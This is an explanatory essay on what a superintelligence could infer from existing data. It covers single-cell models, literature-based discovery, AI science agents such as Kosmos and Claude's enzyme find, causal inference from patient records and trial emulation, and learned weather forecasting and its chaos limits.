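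A simple linear model that had first learned from experiments on a different type of cell worked best. Prior training on the huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than random numbers did. The models evidently learned little about the effects of interventions from observations of cells and more from records of past experiments, which were again the most useful records for this question. Better methods may learn more from the undisturbed cells, since a 2025 comparison of seven models sets no limit on what a superintelligence could do.

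Other groups had similar results. In the Pfizer study *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep models with a simple baseline. *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three leading models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus seen in other groups. On four datasets, a calibration method with no neural network matched or beat deep models.

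By 2026 the evidence was a little less one-sided. Comparisons such as *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* now include simple averages as baselines from the start. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks in which foundation models do perform better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The choice of measure matters because most genes barely respond to most interventions, so predicting the average scores well even though it doesn't help anyone find the exceptions.

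Missing variables probably explain much of the contrast with AlphaFold. A protein's sequence nearly determines its shape, but a cell's RNA levels don't determine what it will do next, because its response also depends on how much of each protein it already contains, which chemical tags those proteins carry and how its DNA is packed. The standard datasets record none of this. A superintelligence might infer some of it from the RNA, but where two cells have the same RNA profile and different proteins, it could only give the probability of each response.

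### Fish oil and cold fingers

Reading published papers can also produce a new idea when the facts behind it are spread across papers that different people read. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* recounts that Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". If some papers link A to B, and others link B to C, there may be a link from A to C that nobody has noticed.

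Swanson's first case, in 1986, was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. *EpiphaNet* describes the steps. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients have thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than other people. Swanson then looked for papers on these traits that didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, and some reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that the two sets of papers are also linked by blood platelets, which clump together more in Raynaud's patients and less in people who take fish oil.

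Swanson ran no experiments, and his idea was apparently new. But his conclusion could be false even if each link were true. If Raynaud's disease makes the blood thicker, but thick blood doesn't cause the attacks, thinning the blood won't stop them.

Three years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers justified the trial by fish oil's effect on blood vessels, so they may have arrived at the idea without Swanson. PeaceHealth's *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)*, a page for patients, describes a trial with the same dose in which the vessel spasms became less severe in 5 of 11 people. Fish oil helped those who had Raynaud's on its own but not those whose symptoms came from another illness.

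This is encouraging, but 11 patients are too few to show how large the benefit is. The trial also found a difference between two kinds of patient, which Swanson's chain of facts did not predict. He later made other links, including one between magnesium and migraine.

Swanson's example makes the method look easier than it is, because we hear about fish oil and not about the other candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a computer to list everything that shared connections with Raynaud's and ranked the entries by how many they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more refined score moved it down to 1,512th. Testing the first list in order, with 32 patients per trial, would require nearly 33,000 patients to reach fish oil.

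Filters shorten the list. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986, in which 1,852 terms occurred together with Raynaud's. At most 8% of these terms were useful links to fish oil. With one ranking method, fish oil rose from 128th place to 45th after a trained classifier and a filter for term type removed most of the links. Such filters are easier to tune when you already know the right answer. A superintelligence could judge each chain by its biology instead of counting shared words, and would presumably do far better, but the literature contains many plausible chains that no one has tested.

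### Tails from other viruses

Language models can now analyse the content of papers as well as count the words. In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result concerns bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria.

José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent about ten years studying pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like shells. The same pieces turn up in quite different species, which was puzzling because a shell needs a tail to attach to a bacterium, and a phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds. The group discovered in the laboratory that the shells can pick up tails from many different phages. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist how the pieces reach such different species. Two days later it returned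 five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was the one they had confirmed.

The objection is that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 Penadés's own group reported, in the title of a paper, that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread in nature. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had been given this paper. The remaining step was to see that the pieces of DNA could use tails from different phages. The group had at first assumed that the shells could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but later found that they can also pick up loose tails outside it.

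That makes the achievement smaller but not worthless. The co-scientist combined published facts, much as Swanson had, and got past an assumption that had held up experts for years, though perhaps only because it overlooked their reason for making it. Either way, only the experiments showed that its first hypothesis was true and not just the best-sounding of five. One match is also weak evidence of how often its first choice is right.

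### An enzyme system in public databases

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude had found a new biological system in DNA databases. For *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for about 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they started with more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to about twenty.

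One agent found that the DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes repeated at regular intervals, in units about 200 letters long. Another gene sits next to the repeats. Yoon and colleagues named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. They argue that ordinary search programs would miss it because those programs detect only features specified in advance.

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one giant phage and the stretch of DNA beside it. The new steps were recognising the repeats, connecting them with the neighbouring gene and proposing that the three belong together.

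In 2022, other researchers published measurements of the RNA that a phage called SA1 produces as it infects bacteria. They hadn't studied ART, but their data showed that the repeats produce large numbers of short RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* in their own laboratory and found short RNAs again, without a viral infection. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the system's function as unknown.

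Anthropic compares the pattern to CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Japanese researchers noticed its unusual DNA repeats in 1987. In 2005, three groups compared the DNA between the repeats with sequence databases and found that some of it matched viruses, which suggested that bacteria keep pieces of DNA from past invaders. A 2007 experiment confirmed this by showing that bacteria that had gained such a piece could resist the matching virus. Researchers had therefore used existing data to reach the right hypothesis about what CRISPR does, but only about 18 years after the repeats were first reported. Research on ART is not much further along than research on CRISPR was in 1987.

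Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his group had made the discovery first. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports him as saying that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 experiment to identify the RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

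Mestre accepts that he can't show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search involved far more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also stresses the expertise of the people guiding the agents.

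The dispute matters more for how much credit Claude deserves than for what the databases contained. If Mestre is right about his own work, people had already found the same pattern in public data. If Claude found it independently, two searches of the same records led to the same system, which is good evidence that the pattern is real. Either way, the example supports the modest claim that the records hold more than people have extracted, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can work out from them what ART is for.

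### Mining other people's datasets

These examples are successes that someone chose to announce. To judge a method, we also need to know how often it goes wrong, which the developers of one system have measured. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which takes a dataset and a research goal from a scientist, then works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data and searching the literature. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, and ends with a few reports in which each statement cites its source.

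Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists judged 79.4% to be accurate. The results differed by type:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the dataset | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
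| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Kosmos was weakest at interpretation, which is where new ideas come from. More than four in ten of its 19 interpretive statements failed the check, although 19 is too few for a precise figure. A scientist who wanted to build on these statements would have to verify each one first. Kosmos's developers ran this evaluation themselves, on three reports they considered representative.

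In one run, Kosmos received measurements from the brains of 17 mice. In some of the mice, researchers had activated nerve cells that lower body temperature, and the cooling protected the brain from injury. Kosmos had to find out which chemical changes might explain the protection. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which takes less energy than making new ones. The researchers had reached the same conclusion but hadn't yet published it. For the 15 substances that changed most, Kosmos calculated changes almost identical in size to theirs.

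Kosmos went further and argued that the brains weren't also making more of these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues caution that the data can't settle this. The measurements gave the amount of each substance at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it or using it up. The amount could stay the same even if the brain was making more, as long as it was also using more. A more careful analyst would have noticed the gap in the data but couldn't have filled it. Researchers could fill it by giving new mice a labelled nutrient and measuring how quickly the label turns up in the building blocks.

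## Cause and effect from patient records

Patient records often lack an important measurement, as the mouse data did. Hospitals and insurers record which drugs people took and what happened to them afterwards, but rarely all the reasons one person took a drug and another didn't. Those reasons may also affect who recovers.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose 1,000 people have the same illness and half of them take a drug for it.

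| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 400 | 100 |
| Did not take it | 200 | 300 |

Of the patients who took the drug, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. In world A, the drug caused the difference. Every patient has an 80% chance of recovering with it and a 40% chance without it, so giving it to all 1,000 patients would produce 800 recoveries. In world B, the drug does nothing. The healthier half of the patients took it, and 80% of them would have recovered anyway. Giving it to everyone would produce 600 recoveries, the same as giving it to no one.

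In world B, the patients' health is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Each row of the records is as probable in one world as in the other, so no number of additional rows would change the odds between them. To tell the worlds apart, even a more intelligent reader would need an assumption or a variable from outside the table.

An experiment would quickly distinguish the two worlds. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, 80% of patients recover with it and 40% without it in world A, while 60% recover in both groups in world B. Each patient then provides about an eighth of a bit of evidence on average, so 80 patients provide about ten bits.

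The table does limit how large the drug's effect could be. If everyone took the drug, the 500 people who actually took it would still have 400 recoveries, and the other 500 could have anywhere from 0 to 500. Treating everyone would therefore produce between 400 and 900 recoveries. By the same argument, treating no one would produce between 200 and 700. Treating everyone instead of no one could add as many as 700 recoveries or prevent as many as 300. The economist Charles Manski published limits of this kind in 1990, and a superintelligence with only this table could not narrow them. The drug's effect is not identifiable from these records, just as the Sun's mass in kilograms is not identifiable from the orbital data.

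### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, now known as Pearl's hierarchy. The first level is seeing, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. The second is doing, such as whether a headache will go away if we take an aspirin. The third is imagining, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

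Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that complete knowledge at one level almost never determines the answers at the next, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" means that a system of causes drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another that produces the same records but responds differently when someone intervenes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes each level as a projection of the one above, much as objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow.

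Patient records can even make a harmful drug look beneficial. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. In another of their examples, giving a treatment to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, but the quarter of people it would help never take it, and the records show no link between the treatment and recovery.

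Experiments also leave some questions unanswered. If half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups of a drug trial, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure as many people as it harms.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) compares the number of bits needed to describe what observation can reveal about a system with the number needed to describe the effects of intervening in it. It constructs systems in which the first number stays fixed as variables are added, while the second grows with the square of the number of variables. A machine trained only to predict the records of such a system may learn little about the effects of intervening in it. These are worst cases, so real systems may be easier.

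The theorem applies to a reasoner who has only lower-level data and no other knowledge of the system, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't make causal inference impossible. Someone who knows the mechanisms can work out the effect of any intervention. For example, nobody has moved a planet, but we can use Newton's laws to calculate how moving one would affect the others.

### What can rescue the inference

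If the records include the confounders, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients who are alike in those respects. This works in the invented example where the drug seemed to help. A quarter of the people there have a natural resistance to the disease, which nobody records. The drug raises their survival from 70% to 100% but cuts everyone else's from 30% to zero. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have. Suppose the records include blood pressure:

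| | Share of patients | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 25% survival if everyone takes the drug and 40% if no one does, which are the true figures. The analyst did not need to see the resistance, because blood pressure was the only thing connecting it to the doctors' decisions. If the doctors had also gone by how well each patient looked, without writing it down, the same calculation would have given a wrong answer. The method also needs both treated and untreated people of each kind. In world B all the healthy patients took the drug, so even with a perfect record of their health, there would be no untreated healthy patients to compare them with.

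In a natural experiment, chance or an unrelated rule decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are similar, much as they would be in a trial. In London in 1854, two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, but only one still drew it from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage. John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 37 among the other's. Snow didn't run a trial, but he still had to collect new data. Official records listed the deaths but often not the water company, so he went door to door to ask, and tested the water for salt when people didn't know.

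Timing helps because a cause can't come after its effect, and because lasting differences between people don't explain why a change begins just after a treatment does. Known mechanisms help when a treatment works only through a step that someone has measured, such as tar in a smoker's lungs. An analyst can then work out how much the treatment changes the step and how much the step changes the outcome, even if the reason for the treatment is unrecorded. Pearl's conditions for this, called the front-door criterion, require, among other things, that the unrecorded reason doesn't directly influence the step. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) points out that observational data may be all we have for some questions, such as how stress in pregnancy affects the fetus, because researchers aren't allowed to put pregnant women under stress.

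A superintelligence would probably find natural experiments that people have overlooked, such as changes in clinic rules or drug shortages. It would still need reasons to believe each assumption it made in interpreting them, and patient records often can't provide them. Those reasons usually come from biology, and so largely from past experiments.

### Hormones and the heart

Doctors prescribe hormones to relieve hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. In the United States, prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because observational studies suggested that hormones also protected the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, an analysis that pooled these studies in 1998 found 34% less coronary heart disease among women who took oestrogen with progestin.

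The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, it reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for heart disease (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), meaning that the rate of heart disease was 29% higher in the women on hormones than in those on the placebo.

The obvious explanation is confounding. A 2005 post on Andrew Gelman's blog attributed the error to systematic differences between women who took hormones and women who didn't, and raised the question of whether propensity scores could have found and solved the problem. A propensity score is a patient's chance of receiving a treatment, given everything on record about her. Comparing women with equal scores balances the recorded differences but may leave the unrecorded ones.

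Many of the older studies also had a timing problem, because they compared current hormone users with women who had never taken hormones. If hormones cause heart attacks mainly in the first year or two, a woman who has taken them for five years has already come through the dangerous period. Women who had a fatal heart attack in the first year are missing from the current users.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, corrected for this by treating old records from the Nurses' Health Study as a sequence of trials. For each one, they split the eligible women into those who started hormones and those who didn't, and followed both groups from the start of that trial, whatever the women did later. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period. It was 0.84 for women within ten years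 of menopause and 1.12 for the others. They conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the nurses' data seemed to contradict the actual trial. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, also finds that the two kinds of study agree on an early rise in heart disease.

Most of the nurses' data existed before 2002, and anyone could have used them to estimate the risk in the first two years. The estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 2.20. If no confounding remains, it provides about seven bits in favour of an early hazard ratio of 1.29 over one of 0.70. It provides fewer than two bits in favour of 1.29 over no effect. A better reasoner could therefore have rejected the idea that hormones protect the heart from the start of treatment, but could not have been confident that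 they harm it.

There were other warnings. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* notes that some observational studies had found no protection, and that in one study, adjusting for the women's socioeconomic status gave results like those of the trials. A stronger warning than anything in the nurses' records came from an earlier experiment, a trial in women who already had heart disease. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, that trial found no overall benefit and a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year.

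The old records look clearer in hindsight than they were. Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they chose their method. Someone working in 2001 would have had to choose among many reasonable analyses, some of which showed protection.

The old studies may also have been partly right. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* argues that trials have since confirmed the benefit for women under 60 who recently went through menopause. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compared 26 trials with 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019. The women in the trials were older and sicker. Both kinds of study found more blood clots in the veins among women on hormones, but the observational studies also found 21% fewer heart attacks. So the records may have been reasonably accurate for younger women, and doctors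 then applied the findings to older ones.

### Thirty-two trials from insurance claims

We can't tell from one famous case how often patient records give the right answer, but researchers now have a standard way to find out. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) describes how an analyst specifies the trial that would answer a question and then imitates it with the records. If someone has actually run that trial, we can compare the results.

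The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials using insurance claims from three American databases. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. For each trial, the researchers defined the entry rules, treatments and outcomes using information recorded in insurance claims. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered their plan before comparing outcomes.

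The correlation between the trthe trials' results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. In 66% of cases, the database estimate lay within the trial's confidence interval. For the 16 emulations that matched their trials most closely, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of estimates lay within the interval. For the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50%. These numbers are probably better than a random selection of trials would give, because the project picked trials that looked feasible to imitate and split them into close and loose matches after the fact.

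Five of the hazard ratios show what went right and wrong:

| Trial | Treatment | Trial result | Records before adjustment | Records after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes drug | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes drug | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PLATO | Anti-clotting drug | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| IMPACT | Lung disease drug | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| ONTARGET | Blood pressure drug | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

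Adjusting for recorded confounders removed most of the error for the LEADER trial but only part of it for SAVOR-TIMI. SAVOR-TIMI used a placebo, which nobody takes in ordinary practice, so in the claims data the researchers compared the new drug with a much cheaper class of older ones. The two groups probably differed in income, which insurance claims capture poorly.

In PLATO, patients started treatment in hospital. Insurance claims don't list drugs given there, so the database study could include only people who lived long enough to go home. In IMPACT, some patients had to stop their usual treatment when they entered the trial, which doctors don't normally ask of patients. Stopping may itself have caused flare-ups. The trial and the records may therefore have measured different effects. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* finds that such differences account for much of the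 disagreement across the whole project.

ONTARGET is more worrying because the researchers classed it as a close match, yet the records showed a 17% benefit where the trial found none. Wang and Schneeweiss say design differences, chance and leftover confounding are hard to tell apart.

Researchers can look for a missing variable by checking an outcome that the drug shouldn't affect, or one where its effect is already known. If a heart drug seems to prevent pneumonia, the groups being compared probably differ in some unrecorded way. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 such outcomes, and 83% came out as expected. But five of the six emulations that failed a check still agreed well with their trials, so a failed check was a poor guide to which results were wrong.

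The agreement was weaker in a broader sample. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials and found a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 for the 62 closest matches. Individual observational studies that don't set out to copy a trial are also unreliable. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found that such studies agreed with trials on average, but 17.6% of the comparisons showed significant differences in opposite directions.

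### Forecasts made before the trial

An analyst who already knows a trial's result can adjust the method, even unintentionally, until the records give the same result. The fairest test is therefore a forecast made before the trial's result is known. Wang and colleagues write that all the emulations in their review came after the trials, but two from RCT-DUPLICATE did not.

Those two forecasts were close to the trial results. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the forecast was a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, the forecast was 1.35 and the trial found 1.28. The PRONOUNCE result is weak evidence, because the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79 and almost any forecast would have passed. Less careful studies have a worse record. In 16 comparisons that Wang and colleagues cite, observational studies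 published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

A harder test came in 2025 with SURPASS-CVOT, a trial of whether the diabetes drug tirzepatide prevents heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths better than an older drug, dulaglutide. Two teams with members at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tried to imitate the trial using insurance claims. Ostrominski, Ortega-Montiel and colleagues presented *Emulation of the Study of Tirzepatide Compared with Dulaglutide* in June 2025, while the trial was still running. They matched 15,775 pairs of patients and found 37% fewer events with tirzepatide. Among the 54% of patients whose long-term blood sugar was recorded, the reduction was 23% after adjusting for it. They concluded that tirzepatide appeared superior.

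The other team, Krüger, Schneeweiss and colleagues, published *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025). According to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Prediction of the SURPASS-CVOT Cardiovascular Outcome Trial in Healthcare Claims Data*, they planned to finish their analysis before the trial's results became public. They fixed their protocol before the results came out, but not their analysis, which was still under way. Their hazard ratio was 0.83, a reduction of 17%.

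The trial found a reduction of 8%, Clinical Trials Arena reported around the start of August. Its confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.01. The trial had more than 13,000 patients and showed that tirzepatide was no worse than dulaglutide, but did not show that it was better, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SURPASS-CVOT* (2026). Both teams got the direction right but overestimated the benefit, one of them badly. Someone choosing a drug in June 2025 would have had no easy way to tell which analysis to trust.

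Krüger and colleagues also imitated SUSTAIN-6, an older trial of the drug semaglutide. Their hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined was 0.68, close to the trial's 0.74, and it passed all their tests of agreement. But for deaths alone, the hazard ratio was 0.58 in the records and 1.05 in the trial. They attribute this difference to confounding they couldn't remove. Perhaps doctors were less likely to start semaglutide in patients who were already very ill, for reasons that weren't recorded in insurance claims.

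They responded by leaving deaths out of their further comparisons of semaglutide with the drug that had stood in for the placebo. They made good use of an old experiment, which showed them where the records could not be trusted. A superintelligence could make the same comparison for thousands of old trials and learn for which kinds of patients, drugs and outcomes the records are unreliable. It would presumably forecast the results of new trials much better than either Boston team, at least for drugs similar to those already tested.

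Researchers already use such records where they have no trial to check against. BMJ Group's *Findings from clinical practice will help inform shared decision making* describes a 2026 study of adding tirzepatide to standard care, a question on which trial evidence is limited. Krüger and colleagues compared tirzepatide with semaglutide for preventing heart attacks and strokes when no trial had done so directly, and found a hazard ratio of 1.06 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.18). They expected less confounding here because their comparison of tirzepatide with dulaglutide had agreed with the trial even on deaths. But a bias one-tenth as strong, on a logarithmic scale, as the one in the semaglutide result for deaths would produce the whole 6% difference.

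## Weather forecasts learned from past weather

Weather records have fewer gaps than insurance claims, which leave out much of what decides who gets a drug. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the temperature, wind, pressure and moisture that shape tomorrow's weather. Physicists have known the main equations for over a century, and each forecast can be checked within days. The main obstacle is noise in the measurements, because the atmosphere magnifies small errors.

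### Learning from reconstructed weather

To make a conventional weather forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how each box will change. In the past few years, researchers have also trained neural networks to make forecasts by learning from past weather.

Most of the examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Old observations have gaps, so ECMWF runs a physics-based model and keeps correcting it with measurements from the time. This produces a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour.

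GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was among the first networks to rival the physics-based forecasts. It works like this:

1. The network receives two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later.
2. During training, a program compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error.
3. To look further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as input and repeats the step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

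Training on squared error makes forecasts blurry. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that puts it over the wrong town is penalised twice, once for each town. Forecasting half a storm over each town halves the expected error, though no such storm will occur. GenCast, Google DeepMind's next system, avoids this by producing many separate forecasts. It starts each one from random noise and refines it into a plausible next state. If 30 of 50 forecasts put the storm over the first town, the chance of it hitting there is about 60%.

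Learned models have beaten the best physics-based models on common measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*). Weather services now rely on them. When ECMWF (2025) put AIFS ENS, a learned system of 51 parallel forecasts, into daily use, it reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. It replaced the system with a second version in May 2026. One of the learned models at NOAA, the American weather agency, produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing that the conventional model needs, and the agency's new models may extend the useful range of forecasts by up to a day (Jacobs, *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*).

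This is a clear success for existing data, since the networks gained their skill from old records, but those records already contained a lot of physics. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model, and so do the starting states for most learned forecasts, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in 2026, it had to upgrade AIFS ENS at the same time, because the first version made worse forecasts from the new model's starting states. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that goes straight from observations to forecasts. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) that even projects of this kind use observational products with physical modelling built in. They also warn that learned models can do worse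 than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which have no precedent in the training data.

The success of learned weather forecasts is a reason to be cautious about calling a dataset too small. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Such estimates assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely matched today and see what happened next. The whole atmosphere almost never repeats itself, so finding a match would require a very long record. Neural networks instead learn how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, and they can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. About 40 years of records were enough for them. The old estimate applied only to one way of using the data, and a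 superintelligence might well get around other limits of that sort.

### How fast errors grow

Better methods can't remove the errors in today's measurements. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two nearly identical states drift apart exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and it doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown to e₀ × 2^(t/d). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size you can tolerate, E. That happens after

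T = d × log₂(E / e₀) days.

If errors double every two days, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller extends the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. At that rate, forecasting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would require an initial error about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerable one.

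Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Vonich and Hakim measured a doubling time of about one day in GraphCast. At that rate, cutting the initial error a thousandfold would extend the forecast by only about ten days.

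With this formula, forecasts could reach any distance ahead if the measurements kept improving. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there might be a limit however good the measurements became, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a single cloud spreads within hours, while an error in the position of a large storm system takes days to spoil the forecast.

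Suppose errors the size of a large storm system take five days to ruin a forecast. Errors in features a third as wide take 2.5 days to grow to that size, errors in features a third as wide again take 1.25 days to reach the previous size, and so on. Each finer level of measurement then adds half as much time as the one before:

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … = 10 days.

In this example, the forecast never lasts longer than ten days, no matter how fine the measurements are. Many meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary exponential growth of errors.

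Researchers still dispute how strictly the limit applies to the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for the weather, as he later acknowledged. More complete simulations still have a limit, but it is longer than two weeks. In them, tiny errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, by which time they have destroyed the forecast.

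### Starting states chosen afterwards

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test whether weather could be forecast further ahead. They started a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have altered the error. They then adjusted the numbers to reduce the error and repeated this many times, gradually extending the period they were fitting.

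They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting state to fit the next 32 days of weather, and the resulting forecasts stayed useful by the conventional standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in such states, so the adjusted versions are not obviously implausible.

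These results can't be used to make real forecasts, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather for the following weeks to choose the starting state. They acknowledge that they have no way to find such a state in real time. They claim that suitable starting states exist, and that the atmosphere may therefore be predictable for longer than people thought.

There is reason to doubt even that, because the procedure can adjust about 10.8 million numbers in a starting state, which gives it many ways to compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei with a different design. In four-day forecasts, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Much of GraphCast's improvement apparently came from compensating for its own mistakes rather than from a more accurate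 description of the atmosphere.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. A wrong starting state and a wrong model therefore explain the failed forecast about equally well, which is another case of underdetermination.

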